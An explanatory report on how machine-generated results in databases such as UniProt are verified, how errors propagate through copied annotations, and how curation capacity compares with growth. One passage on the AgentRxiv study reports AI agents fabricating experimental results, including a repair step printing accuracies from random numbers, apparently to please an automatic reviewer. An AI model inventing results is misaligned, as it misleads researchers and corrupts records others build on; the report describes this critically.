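# Human verification of machine-generated results in shared scientific databases

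## What shared databases hold and what it means to verify an entry

A shared scientific database stores results that many researchers and programs add to or use. Biologists look up proteins in such databases, chemists look up crystals, and mathematicians look up theorems. An entry is one stored record, including its data, its description and any information the database keeps about its origin. People wrote the entries in the early databases, but a great many entries now hold machine-generated results, which are findings, predictions, annotations, texts or proofs that software or an AI system produced without a person deriving them.

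Verification means finding out whether a stored result is correct. Most entries in the largest protein database have not been verified, yet other researchers and AI systems routinely build on them. A wrong result can then spread to later results that copy it, cite it or come from models trained on it, which is called error propagation. How bad the problem gets depends on how fast results arrive and how fast people can check them. Interpreting either rate requires knowing what an entry is and what checking one involves.

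The main kinds of database hold rather different things:

- UniProt stores protein sequences and functions. An entry covers one protein from one organism: its chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, plus a name and a set of annotations. An annotation is a statement attached to an entry, such as what the protein does or where in the cell it sits.
- The AlphaFold database stores protein shapes that the AI system AlphaFold predicted. Each entry is a list of predicted atom positions for one sequence, with scores for how far to trust them.
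- Materials databases, such as the Materials Project, store crystals. An entry gives the atoms, their repeating arrangement and computed properties such as stability. Nobody has ever made many of these crystals.
- Preprint servers, such as arXiv and bioRxiv, store manuscripts that have not yet gone through peer review. Here the entry is the text with its authors, date and earlier versions.
- Proof libraries store mathematics in a language that software can check. Each entry pairs a precise statement with a proof of it.

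### From deposited DNA to a protein name

Researchers rarely determine a protein's sequence from the protein itself. Most sequences in UniProtKB, UniProt's main collection, are translations of coding regions that researchers submitted to the public DNA archives, according to an online course from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that co-runs UniProt. In an example from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), the DNA record DQ489526.1 has 13 marked coding regions, the first of which is 957 bases long, from base 2784 to base 3740. Software takes these bases three at a time, looks up each triplet in the genetic code for vertebrate mitochondria and writes out the matching amino acids. The result is protein record ABE99438.1, NADH dehydrogenase subunit 1.

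Errors can enter this early because the borders of a gene are often predicted too. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* describes a warning sign in sequences named "uncharacterized". If nearly all of a trusted protein matches only about half of the stored sequence, software may have fused two genes into one.

UniProtKB has two parts, TrEMBL and Swiss-Prot. The new sequence starts in TrEMBL, which holds the unreviewed entries, those that only software has processed. Swiss-Prot holds the reviewed entries, each of which a curator has examined. A curator is an expert employed to examine, correct and describe database entries. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) traces Swiss-Prot back to 1986. In January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted about 575,000 entries in Swiss-Prot and 203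 million in TrEMBL.

For unreviewed entries in UniProt, software first tries to add annotations by rule. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe how a classification tool assigns the sequence to a protein family and a rule then gives it properties that experiments have established for other members of the family. Giving a new entry the annotation of a similar entry is called annotation transfer. A reply on the bioinformatics forum Biostars, under the question *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?*, gives an example. The unreviewed entry A0A2D1GRS1 got its name from rule ARBA00012944, and anyone can click through to the rule and to the entry's previous name.

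Rules are enough to name a protein as familiar as NADH dehydrogenase subunit 1. Until 2022, a translated sequence that fit no rule would have stayed an "uncharacterized protein", along with more than 50 million others. Now it goes to ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research. According to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, ProtNLM names the TrEMBL proteins that the usual automatic systems could not annotate. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of its developers, compares it to machine translation, with an amino-acid sequence as the input and an English name as the output. The developers trained it on pairs of sequences and names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or tidying names they thought unsuitable. A later version also takes in the name of the organism, which makes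 "capsid protein" more likely for a virus and less likely for anything else.

Levy Karin and Steinegger (2025), in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, summarize the developers' own evaluation of the names ProtNLM generates. ProtNLM produced exactly the name on file in 57% of the test cases. Curators examined a sample of the rest, from which the developers estimated that another 35% of all cases were correct but worded differently. In the remaining 8%, the name was neither supported nor rejected.

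That adds up to 92%, which probably overstates how good the names now in the database are. The test set came from about 18 million later UniProt entries, far more than Swiss-Prot holds, so an exact match must often have meant agreement with a name that other software had assigned. The model is also meant for proteins that have no informative name, which are presumably harder to name. Levy Karin and Steinegger also describe work by Durairaj and colleagues, who found that ProtNLM's names varied more in meaning for proteins without any functional annotation than for well-annotated ones, as one would expect if some of the names were made up. A newer version of the model changed many of those names back to "uncharacterized protein".

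A user who opens the finished entry can see two warnings, the status "unreviewed" and an evidence tag on the name. Vora, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*, explain that such tags let users trace a statement back to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm. The tag on this name shows that it came from an algorithm.

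To move the entry into Swiss-Prot, a curator would start almost from scratch. According to *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014), curators verify the sequence by hand, read the relevant papers in full, weigh the output of several prediction tools, reconcile conflicts, choose a recommended name, and link every statement to its source. If nobody has published on the protein, the curator has only predictions to weigh, so reviewed entries can rest on predictions too. In Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), only 21.2% of reviewed entries have evidence at protein level, while 66.9% rest on resemblance to other proteins. These figures cover evidence that the protein exists, not whether the annotation of its function is right.

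### Evidence labels, provenance and confidence scores

An evidence label records what kind of support a statement has. UniProt and many other databases take their labels from a shared vocabulary, listed in full on Ontobee, a public index of such vocabularies. ECO:0000352 marks evidence that a person used to make the statement, and ECO:0000501 marks evidence that software used. Neither code shows whether the statement is correct.

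Provenance goes further by recording where a result came from and which earlier results it depends on. Each entry page in the AlphaFold database, for instance, includes the alignment of related sequences behind its prediction, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. A sceptical user can use the alignment to check whether the prediction was based on many related sequences or just a few. The provenance of a ProtNLM name is much less detailed. It identifies only the model, which was trained on more than 200 million pairs of sequences and names, and no tag can identify the pairs responsible for a given name.

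A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. ProtNLM's score is the likelihood, up to 1, that the model assigns to a name for a given protein. In 2022 the entry page showed only the name, so users had to run a separate notebook to see the score.

Labels with a score of 0.999 or higher can be wrong much more often than once in a thousand. *Deep Prior Framework* presents a set of models for labelling proteins. At a threshold of 0.999, their average precision on the test set was 95.58%, so about one label in 23 was wrong. ProtNLM's score is also hard to interpret because a protein can have several correct names, and the model may split its likelihood between them and give each a low score.

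Scores are still useful for sorting. Li and Bromberg built a model that generates protein descriptions and gives each one a reliability score. On about a thousand Swiss-Prot proteins that the model was not trained on, 26.5% of its descriptions were confident matches. The share was 44.4% among descriptions that passed a simple reliability filter, and it reached 90% with a finer score. Filtering this way leaves fewer proteins with a description.

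UniProt entries also display an "annotation score" out of five. UniProt (2014) computes it by adding up how much annotation an entry has, with more points for experimental evidence. A detailed entry can therefore score quite well even if it is wrong, though the score is easy to mistake for a measure of confidence.

### Levels of verification

The easiest thing to check is format. NCBI, the US center that runs GenBank, publishes naming guidelines that require American spelling, so "uncharacterized protein" passes and "uncharacterised protein" fails. Software can apply rules like this to every entry, but no format check can detect a correctly spelled name on the wrong protein. Slightly more complex checks look for missing data. UniProt runs incoming sets of proteins through a program that looks for genes nearly every related species should have, which reveals incomplete genomes.

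In a check against the literature, the curator compares the entry with published experiments and can catch names that contradict them or claims that go beyond the paper they cite. But the literature may also be wrong. Poux and colleagues describe the case of SIRT5, a human enzyme. An early test-tube study reported that it strips acetyl groups from proteins. A second group then showed that in mice it switches on CPS1, an enzyme of the urea cycle, and credited this to the removal of acetyl groups without demonstrating the link. The field accepted that account for years, and a diligent curator reading everything available in 2010 would have confirmed it. In late 2011, two studies showed that SIRT5's pocket has room for larger groups, malonyl and succinyl, and that the enzyme removes them with strong activity. Later work on mice without SIRT5 found that acetyl levels were unchanged and succinyl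 levels were sharply higher.

Checking an entry against the literature is only as reliable as the papers themselves. Poux and colleagues also cite scientists at the drug company Amgen who could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies.

A rerun repeats the computation on the original data. According to Bateman and colleagues, UniProt routinely takes raw mass-spectrometry data that other laboratories have deposited, reprocesses them to a common standard, and uses the results to confirm that proteins exist. A rerun catches software faults, lax thresholds and results that nobody can reproduce from the original data. It can't detect a contaminated sample, and it does little to check a prediction, because running the same model on the same sequence will normally give the same answer, right or wrong.

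A different computation is the better test for predictions. ProtNLM's developers predicted the shapes of about 1,500 proteins that the model had named Cas9 (the gene-editing enzyme), then searched experimentally determined structures for similar shapes. Of the 100 highest-scoring names, 68 belonged to proteins shaped like Cas9 and 16 to proteins shaped like related components. This is decent support for the names, although the two programs could in principle be wrong about the same proteins.

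An independent experiment avoids this problem by taking new measurements. This is how the SIRT5 error was found, but it takes bench time, materials and sometimes animals. The wrong function also came from an experiment, though, and an experiment establishes only what was measured under the conditions used. SIRT5 may well remove some acetyl in a test tube; the mistake was to assume that it does so in a living cell.

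Formal proof is the most demanding level, and outside mathematics and some software it is mostly out of reach. A person or AI system writes both the statement and the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Most of the effort goes into writing the formal version, and checking a finished one takes little. The program will catch a gap in the reasoning, but it may accept a mistranslated statement because it checks whether the proof fits the formal statement, not whether the statement matches what the author meant. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* and add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to prove things from. A proof assistant therefore could not have settled what SIRT5 does.

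Verification capacity is how much verification can be done in a given time with the available people, instruments and money. Verification pressure is the verification work that arrives in that time divided by the capacity, and when it exceeds 1, some results go unchecked. The pressure depends heavily on the level of verification. For example, a database might gain 10,000 entries a week and have five curators who each have 30 hours a week for literature checks, at an hour per entry. They could check 150 entries, so the pressure would be about 67. For format checks on the same entries, it would be close to zero. The database's managers could truthfully claim that they check every entry, even if curators check only 1.5% of entries against the literature.

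### Correct, new, important

A result can be correct without being new. Annotation transfer, when it works, produces correct statements that add little to what biologists already knew about the protein family, whereas a made-up function is new but wrong. Even experts find it hard to tell correctness from novelty when a protein is poorly known. In UniProt's interview, Gane says that when little information exists, a human reviewer struggles to know whether the model was accurate or "whether it made any discovery".

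An entry's importance is separate from its correctness and novelty. A proof library will accept a correct theorem that nobody needs, and Cornelio and colleagues worry about large numbers of formulas that fit the data but have no scientific meaning. Importance still affects verification because it helps determine which entries get checked first. Swiss-Prot's curators give priority to high-impact papers on previously uncharacterized proteins, to new structures and to variants that cause disease. The reviewed entries are therefore far from a random sample of the database, and a low error rate among them would be weak evidence about the 200 million others. Correctness is the main concern from here on, and novelty and importance are relevant mostly where they affect what gets checked.

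## How stored results are reused, from studies that trace entries

Stored results can be reused through annotation transfer, in which a new entry receives the annotation of a similar one and can then be the source for the next. After a few transfers, a protein may be annotated with a function that someone measured in a rather distant relative.

Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, measured this distance for 10.6 million bacterial protein records. Each record carried an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a code for the reaction that an enzyme speeds up. They compared each protein with the most similar protein that had experimental evidence for the same EC number. In 19% of cases, about 2 million records, the two sequences matched at fewer than 35% of positions. Goudey and colleagues have little confidence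 in these labels and would re-annotate the proteins, though many of the labels may still be right.

Databases also import entries from each other. Proteins translated from a sequence in GenBank, the US archive of DNA sequences, are added to both a companion protein database and TrEMBL. If the sequence is good enough and not a duplicate, RefSeq, a more selective NCBI collection, may make its own copy and annotate it afresh. Some of the resulting proteins help define families in InterPro, a collection of protein-family databases, and software uses those families to annotate later deposits. A database can therefore get back a statement it originally supplied.

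Training a model on a database reuses many entries at once. ProtNLM, for example, learned partly from names that other software had assigned, and the names it assigned are now in the same database. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* states more generally that database errors can lower the accuracy of tools that rely on them.

Results leave the databases and return to them through citation. Researchers copy a protein's function from an entry into a paper, and a curator may later treat that paper as evidence for the entry. AI research agents, which are programs built around a language model that can search the literature, run code and write reports, reuse results in a similar way but much faster. An agent retrieves stored papers, uses them to plan its work and may upload a new report for other agents to find.

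### Typos, sentences and dead links

Copying is usually hard to detect because a correct annotation looks the same whether someone copied it or worked it out, but a repeated spelling mistake can reveal it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries whose descriptions contained "putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". When they grouped the proteins by sequence similarity, 62 of them fell into eight families. Several people are unlikely to have made the same mistake on related proteins, so software had almost certainly copied the description from one to another.

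Six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so a lot of the copying may have happened within one team's software rather than between databases. By 2022 many of the early entries had the right spelling, but Goudey and colleagues still found the typo "putaitve" in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records. The typo does not show that the annotations themselves were wrong, since a protein labelled a "putaitve" kinase may well be a kinase.

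Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, traced sentences through old releases of Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. They split the free-text comments into sentences and recorded which entries contained each sentence in each release. They treated the first entry with a given sentence as its origin and later entries with the same wording as copies. By May 2012, TrEMBL held about 26.7 million sentences, but only about 8,000 different ones. On average, a sentence appeared in about 3,500 TrEMBL entries, compared with about nine in Swiss-Prot.

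Copying also goes from unreviewed entries (TrEMBL) to reviewed ones (Swiss-Prot). Bell and colleagues found 8,649 sentences that seemed to start in TrEMBL and appear later in Swiss-Prot. This may be partly because people wrote some TrEMBL annotations by hand for about two years.

The more worrying pattern, which they called a missing origin, was a sentence that had disappeared from the entry it came from but stayed in others. They counted 8,355 such sentences, 3,835 of them still in the May 2012 release. One stated that a protein "may have an essential function in lipopolysaccharides biosynthesis" (lipopolysaccharides are components of the outer surface of many bacteria). It started in entry P23875 and spread to Q46223. A curator then replaced it in P23875 with a caution that this had only been an early belief, but Q46223 kept the old sentence for another ten releases, or three years.

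A leftover sentence isn't always wrong, though. In another case, UniProt moved a fact about how cells encode the amino acid selenocysteine from the comments to a separate table. Nine entries kept the old sentence, which was out of place but still true. To see how common each situation was, Bell and colleagues read the histories of 122 missing-origin sentences:

| Classification | Sentences | Share |
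|---|---|---|
| Out of step with current biological knowledge ("erroneous") | 36 | 29.5% |
| Same biology, but the wording or format had changed only at the origin | 29 | 23.8% |
| Accurate in the entry that kept it | 28 | 23.0% |
| In too many entries to examine | 15 | 12.3% |
| Too little evidence to decide | 14 | 11.5% |

They sent three of their verdicts to UniProt's helpdesk, which agreed with two and thought that too little was known to settle the third.

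The sample behind the 29.5% contained only sentences that somebody had already changed or removed at the origin. These are much more suspect than average, so the figure is not an error rate for UniProt. Some matches may not be copies, because two curators can independently write "secreted in milk". Tracing of this kind provides good evidence that copying happened, and it can help curators find entries to recheck. Measuring how often stored statements are wrong requires checking a fair sample of the entries themselves, as database audits do.

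Bell and colleagues had to infer where each sentence came from. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank to see how often the source of an annotation is recorded. They found structured information about the source in 73% of the records, about 89 million. In about 9 million of those, the source was a record that GenBank had since removed or merged with another.

Goudey and colleagues regard these dead links as a minimum for the share of records that a correction has failed to reach.

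The true minimum may be lower, because some removed records were only duplicates, with nothing wrong in them. But many records named a source without its version number, so the count misses sources that have changed but still exist.

### One wrong enzyme and its copies

*Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a single mistake through twenty years of databases and papers. The mistake concerns ureidoglycolate, a small molecule many organisms produce when they break down purines, which are building blocks of DNA. One enzyme releases urea from ureidoglycolate, and another releases ammonia. The yeast gene DAL3 codes for the enzyme that releases urea.

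The 1991 paper on the DAL3 sequence called the enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", which was then another name for the urea-releasing enzyme. In 1992 the Enzyme Commission, which classifies enzymes, made that the official name of the ammonia-releasing enzyme, which researchers had found in soybeans. The paper gave neither the reaction nor an EC number, so the Swiss-Prot curator who annotated DAL3 seems to have relied on the name. The entry DAL3_YEAST appeared in October 1993 with the wrong EC number, the one for releasing ammonia.

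The copies came in several generations:

1. Software transferred the wrong number from the yeast entry to thousands of related genes.
2. Researchers studying the matching gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, allA, drew the right reaction but used the yeast enzyme's name. Their test measured a product that both reactions share, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. By October 2000, Swiss-Prot had given the *E. coli* protein the wrong number too.
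3. Another team worked out the three-dimensional structure of the AllA protein and published it with the reaction listed in the databases.
4. Databases then used the structure paper as evidence for the wrong number.

By the last step, a reader would have found a reviewed entry backed by a published experiment. The experiment did solve the enzyme's structure, but it did not test which reaction the enzyme carries out. The mistake also affected disease research. A study of a fungus that causes severe lung infections interpreted its results on the assumption that the fungus's version of the enzyme releases ammonia.

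Percudani and colleagues tested the reaction directly, confirming an earlier experiment by another group. They mixed purified AllA with ureidoglycolate and saw no ammonia. When they added urease, an enzyme that splits urea, ammonia appeared, so AllA must have been producing urea. Of the databases they compared in 2013, only MetaCyc, a collection of metabolic pathways, described both enzymes correctly.

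A person introduced this error in the reviewed part of the database, but errors in automatically predicted genes can spread without any contribution from published papers. Promponas and colleagues describe a fungal entry from May 2010 that joins two unrelated proteins, one of them an aconitase (a metabolic enzyme), apparently because of a genome assembly error. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more fungal entries appeared with "aconitase" in their descriptions, although the proteins don't resemble aconitases.

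### Why corrections often fail to reach the copies

Software can copy an annotation whenever it finds a matching sequence, but correcting the copies requires knowing where they are. According to Goudey and colleagues, a protein record that a database generated from its own DNA record usually updates automatically when the DNA record changes, but an annotation transferred from one entry to another often can't, because nobody recorded the link. Their table of database errors lists no method for dealing with "staleness", in which a copy stays the same after its source has changed.

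Errors can also persist because only the submitter can correct a record in GenBank and its partner archives in Europe and Japan, and the submitter may have changed jobs or lost interest. RefSeq's staff can correct their own copy of a record, but the original stays in GenBank, where software can copy it again.

Databases publish on different schedules, so one may still distribute an old annotation after another has fixed it. Until 2004, even Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL came out at different times. A database that imports an entry just before a correction will keep the error at least until its next import.

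Errors can last even longer in downloaded copies. A laboratory that searches a local copy of a release keeps the errors in it until someone downloads a newer one. Similarly, a correction made after a model's training data were collected won't affect the model unless its developers retrain it. Bell et al. and Goudey et al. used public databases, so their figures don't include outdated private copies.

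Publishing a correct result may not be enough to correct database entries. Several papers had described the DAL3 and AllA enzymes correctly, but nobody had submitted a sequence record with the correct EC number and experimental evidence. Percudani and colleagues submitted one to GenBank, reported the error through UniProt's feedback form and planned to email the curators of the other databases.

### Archives for AI agents

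Some newer archives exist mainly so that AI agents can read and extend each other's work. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built an early one, *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server where agents upload their own reports and search for those of other agents. Reports become available as soon as they are uploaded.

The AgentRxiv study tested whether sharing reports helps agents do research. It had a team of agents look for better ways to prompt a small language model, GPT-4o mini, on 500 mathematics problems. The agents wrote 40 reports in sequence, reading five earlier reports from AgentRxiv and five papers from arXiv before each one. The best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, but it stalled at just under 74% when the agents could not see earlier reports. Three teams working in parallel and sharing their reports reached 79.8%, but they needed 120 reports.

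The best of 40 attempts will look somewhat better than it is, because the agents chose it using the same 500 problems. Reuse probably still helped, since the run without sharing had the same advantage and the winning method from the first experiment also raised scores on three other sets of questions.

Some of the reports contained invented results. When an experiment's code failed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method and printed plausible accuracies based on random numbers. In other cases the agents made up results while writing. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this was partly because an automatic reviewer gave higher scores to drafts with higher numbers. People checked the code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported any accuracy, so the published scores are more reliable than the reports in the archive. Other agents could read a report as soon as it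 was posted, before a person had checked it.

Later projects differ mostly in what they check. *aiXiv* (2025) accepts research proposals and papers by AI systems and combines automated review with a screen for prompt injection, which is text meant to manipulate an AI reader. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) presents ClawdLab, where agents work in labs, verify evidence with software tools and criticize each other's findings, and Beach.Science, a less structured space for agents from different organizations. *ClawXiv* (2026) describes an archive that checks that files are complete, the paper compiles, its signature is valid and it meets a basic content-safety standard, but leaves authors and readers to judge the science.

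*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the research article with a package that agents can run. The package links every claim to raw outputs and keeps a record of failed attempts. In tests on existing research tasks, this format raised the accuracy of answers to questions about the work from 72.4% to 93.7%, but the rate of successful reproduction rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%. Better provenance seems to help much more with finding out what a study did than with reproducing its results.

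Human experts made the final decisions in at least one deployment. *AiraXiv* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform for human and AI authors on which AI reviews are only advisory. The platform also handled submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists, where three AI reviewers assessed each of the 114 papers and a human expert decided whether to accept it. The experts accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and 50% of those by people. In about 78% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher AI score. This is moderate agreement, and it may be inflated if the experts saw the AI reviews before deciding. Accepting a paper also doesn't require anyone to repeat its experiments.

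*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) reports results from Station, a simulated research community in which agents publish papers and build on each other's findings. Du and Chung gave the agents research questions from three recent machine-learning papers but withheld the papers' results. Station recovered 62.7% of the original findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a system in which a central agent assigns the tasks. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the shared archive contributed.

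No person intervened during Station's runs, so agents built on each other's papers without human verification. After the runs, another AI system compared the final reports with the original papers, and experts who didn't know which system had produced each report confirmed that the AI's scoring was reasonable. For two other questions with no original paper to compare against, Du and Chung examined the promising findings themselves. A wrong paper in the archive could still have misled the agents without leaving an obvious error in the final report.

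### Unreplicated findings in the literature

Agents can also pick up errors from human-written papers. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI research systems will inherit the literature's bias toward positive results and reinforce it. Journals publish successes more readily than failures, search tools find those successes, language models summarize them too confidently, and automated reviewers reward the confident summaries.

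Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication across several laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieves only the early studies could write a well-referenced proposal based on ego depletion without making anything up. A second agent might cite that proposal as further support, and a third might count it as confirmation. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering", because the claim appears confirmed although nobody has run a new experiment.

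Chauhan measures the starting problem as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up in replication. For psychology this gives 92% minus 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The 36% comes from an attempt to replicate 100 studies, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Chauhan accepts that the estimate is rough.

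The paper's claim that an AI pipeline can amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18 is much weaker. Chauhan multiplies 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review. Related research inspired these numbers, but nobody measured them in a working AI research system. The total would follow if the three stages had biases of that size, but the calculation can't show that they do.

The evidence that language models overlook corrections is better. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or raised serious concerns, and none mentioned the retractions or concerns. This supports the first part of the argument, that AI systems can take in discredited findings. Chauhan acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet for replication laundering.

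The paper may itself contain a small copying error. It reports that 11 out of 53 landmark cancer studies could be reproduced, whereas Poux and colleagues give 6 out of 53 for the Amgen study. Six out of 53 is about 11%, so someone probably copied the percentage as a count.

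## How fast results arrive and how fast people check them

Once software has copied an error into other entries, it stays there until somebody checks them, so it matters how many entries people can check in a year. UniProt publishes enough counts for a rough estimate.

In January 2026, UniProt held 202,556,314 unreviewed entries and 574,627 reviewed ones, or about 350 to one. UniProt (2025) had counted 573,661 reviewed entries on 15 October 2025, and Expasy gives 576,073 for 4 November 2026. That is a gain of 2,412 in 385 days:

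- 2,412 × 365 ÷ 385 ≈ 2,287 reviewed entries added per year
- 202,556,314 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 88,600 years to review everything that is unreviewed

The rate of 2,287 a year may be too high, because the October 2025 release added no reviewed entries and later releases may include work left over from the summer. Counting only from January to November 2026 gives about 1,885 a year and a wait of 107,000 years. Both rates are net figures, so they leave out any new entries that offset deletions.

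The number of unreviewed entries has also fallen, because UniProt has been moving entries out of its main collection. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted 141.1 million entries due to stay, including those already reviewed. At 2,287 a year, reviewing the unreviewed ones would take about 61,500 years.

None of this accounts for new entries, which now depend mostly on what UniProt admits. UniParc, its archive of protein sequences, already has more than a billion entries. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder also mention a survey of 26,931 sets of genetic material, mostly from environmental samples, that found 1.17 billion protein sequences with no detectable similarity to the reference genomes and protein families used for comparison. If UniProt admitted sequences like these, the stock could grow several times over with no change in how many entries its curators review.

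### How many people do the checking

Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Empowering biological knowledgebases* that there are roughly 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide. This estimate covers all the biological databases that systematically collect experimental results from papers, so UniProt employs only some of these curators. EMBL-EBI's *Highlights Report 2025* (2026) gives a much larger number, 646 full-time equivalents, but that covers the whole institute, including trainees and people who work on other databases.

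If all 200 curators worked only on UniProt, and each spent 1,500 hours a year on literature checks at an hour per entry, they would check 300,000 entries a year. At that rate, the 140.6 million unreviewed entries due to stay would take about 470 years. Hiring a few dozen more curators would therefore make very little difference to a backlog measured this way.

The backlog looks far more manageable when measured in papers. According to *On expert curation and scalability*, UniProt's curators evaluate 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and fully curate 8,000 to 10,000. About 90% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, are outside UniProt's scope, and at most 2–3% of those indexed each year are relevant for curation. If PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, at most 30,000 to 45,000 of them are relevant, or three to six times as many as UniProt fully curates.

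This ratio is somewhat pessimistic, because UniProt doesn't try to curate every relevant paper. Poux and colleagues explain that curators pick a representative subset that covers what is known about a protein, and a fifth paper reporting the same reaction would add little. Wood and colleagues think curating the remaining literature is a considerable but achievable job. They estimate that 3–6% of papers, or 2–3 million, might be suitable for at least one curated database. However, 3–6% of the 37 million article records they cite is 1.1–2.2 million, so their total may be a bit high.

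Verification pressure is therefore about three to six for papers and in the tens of thousands for entries, although the same curators handle both. The difference arises because most unreviewed entries describe proteins that nobody has written a paper about.

### Why 88,600 years is too long

Many entries are near-duplicates. UniProt imports proteins as proteomes, each the full set of proteins translated from one genome, and researchers have sequenced some species many times. Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues (2026) count 1,629 proteomes for the bacterium *E. coli* alone in *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt*. Their method groups the proteins within a species that are at least 90% identical, then picks the proteomes that best represent those groups. It reduced 224,179 proteomes to 22,491. The number of proteins in UniProt fell by 43%, while the number of species with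 a reference proteome rose by 34%.

A curator who has checked one *E. coli* protein doesn't need to repeat the work for 1,600 nearly identical copies. UniProt publishes clusters of similar sequences, drawn from a larger pool than its main collection. In January 2026, 475 million distinct sequences fell into 60.3 million clusters at 50% identity. Reviewing one protein per cluster would still take about 26,400 years. This figure understates the work, because proteins that are only half identical can have different functions.

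Curated rules save much more time. After correcting the SIRT5 entries, UniProt's curators wrote a rule for the whole SIRT5 family, and software used it to annotate more than 3,000 unreviewed entries. If every new reviewed entry led to a rule that covered as many, the remaining 140.6 million entries would take only about 20 years. That assumption is very optimistic, since many families are small and many have no member that anyone has tested, but the estimate shows how much the time needed depends on whether a person has to look at each entry.

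The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, gives a broader measure of this effect. Wood and colleagues report that people or software have inferred more than a billion statements from 1.2 million manually curated ones that are each backed by an experiment, a ratio of over 800 to one.

Writing a good rule takes care, though. The malaria parasite has a distant relative of SIRT5 that lacks the parts needed to grip malonyl and succinyl groups, and it removes medium and long fatty acids instead. So the curators wrote the rule to assign the two specific activities only to proteins that have those parts, and to give the others a vaguer description. With a careless rule, software would have put the same mistake into thousands of entries at once. The curators have checked the rule and its conditions, but nobody has examined the 3,000 proteins individually.

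People probably never look at most entries. EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt* reports that more than 15,000 scientific publications mention UniProt or its resources. Even if each had involved examining 100 different unreviewed proteins, that would be only 1.5 million entries, about 1% of those due to stay. More than 183,000 patents also mention UniProt, but they probably concentrate on a small number of medically useful proteins.

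An error in an entry that nobody opens can still do harm, because programs read the database in bulk. EMBL-EBI's data services receive 121 million requests on an average day, and models such as ProtNLM train on obscure entries too. So curators can reasonably put off checking a single obscure entry, but an error shared by thousands of them is worth finding.

### Why it is also too short

The division is based on one review per entry, but UniProt's curators have to revisit entries. Poux and colleagues report that they updated the SIRT5 entries several times in two years. Just three key papers led them to rewrite the human and mouse entries, annotate the malaria protein, add modification sites to 28 entries and create new vocabulary terms. Meanwhile, other groups were still publishing papers on the activity that the new experiments had ruled out in living cells, and the curators had to assess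 those papers too.

Recent statistics also indicate that a good part of the work goes into entries that already count as reviewed. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the number of distinct references in Swiss-Prot rose by 8,006, from 306,849 to 314,855, or more than three for every entry added. The number of reviewed entries with evidence at protein level rose by 3,203, while Swiss-Prot grew by only 2,412 entries. Ignoring deletions, about 800 older entries must have gained such evidence, even if every new entry had it.

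The number of revised entries is a poor measure of that work. Expasy lists revised annotations in 506,048 entries between the last two releases, 88% of the reviewed section. A couple of hundred people can't have reread that many entries in that time, so most of the revisions must be bulk changes such as a new cross-reference or a reworded term.

The remaining entries are also likely to be harder to review than the ones already done. Twenty species account for 21.4% of Swiss-Prot, led by humans, mice and the plant *Arabidopsis*, which laboratories have studied for decades. A curator reviewing an unstudied bacterium from a hot spring will often find predictions but no papers.

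Neither figure in years is a forecast. UniProt's curators probably come close to keeping up with well-studied protein families that a rule can cover. But they have no real prospect of reviewing every protein that lacks a tested relative, at any staffing level a funder would consider.

### What curation costs and who pays

Karp (2016), in *How Much Does Curation Cost?*, calculated that curating EcoCyc, a database about *E. coli*, cost $219 per article, averaged over five years. That was 6–15% of what a journal charged to publish an open-access article, and 0.088% of the cost of the research behind it. Karp runs EcoCyc and was answering concerns from officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) about the cost of curation, so he had an interest in the result. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than 1% of the cost of the research.

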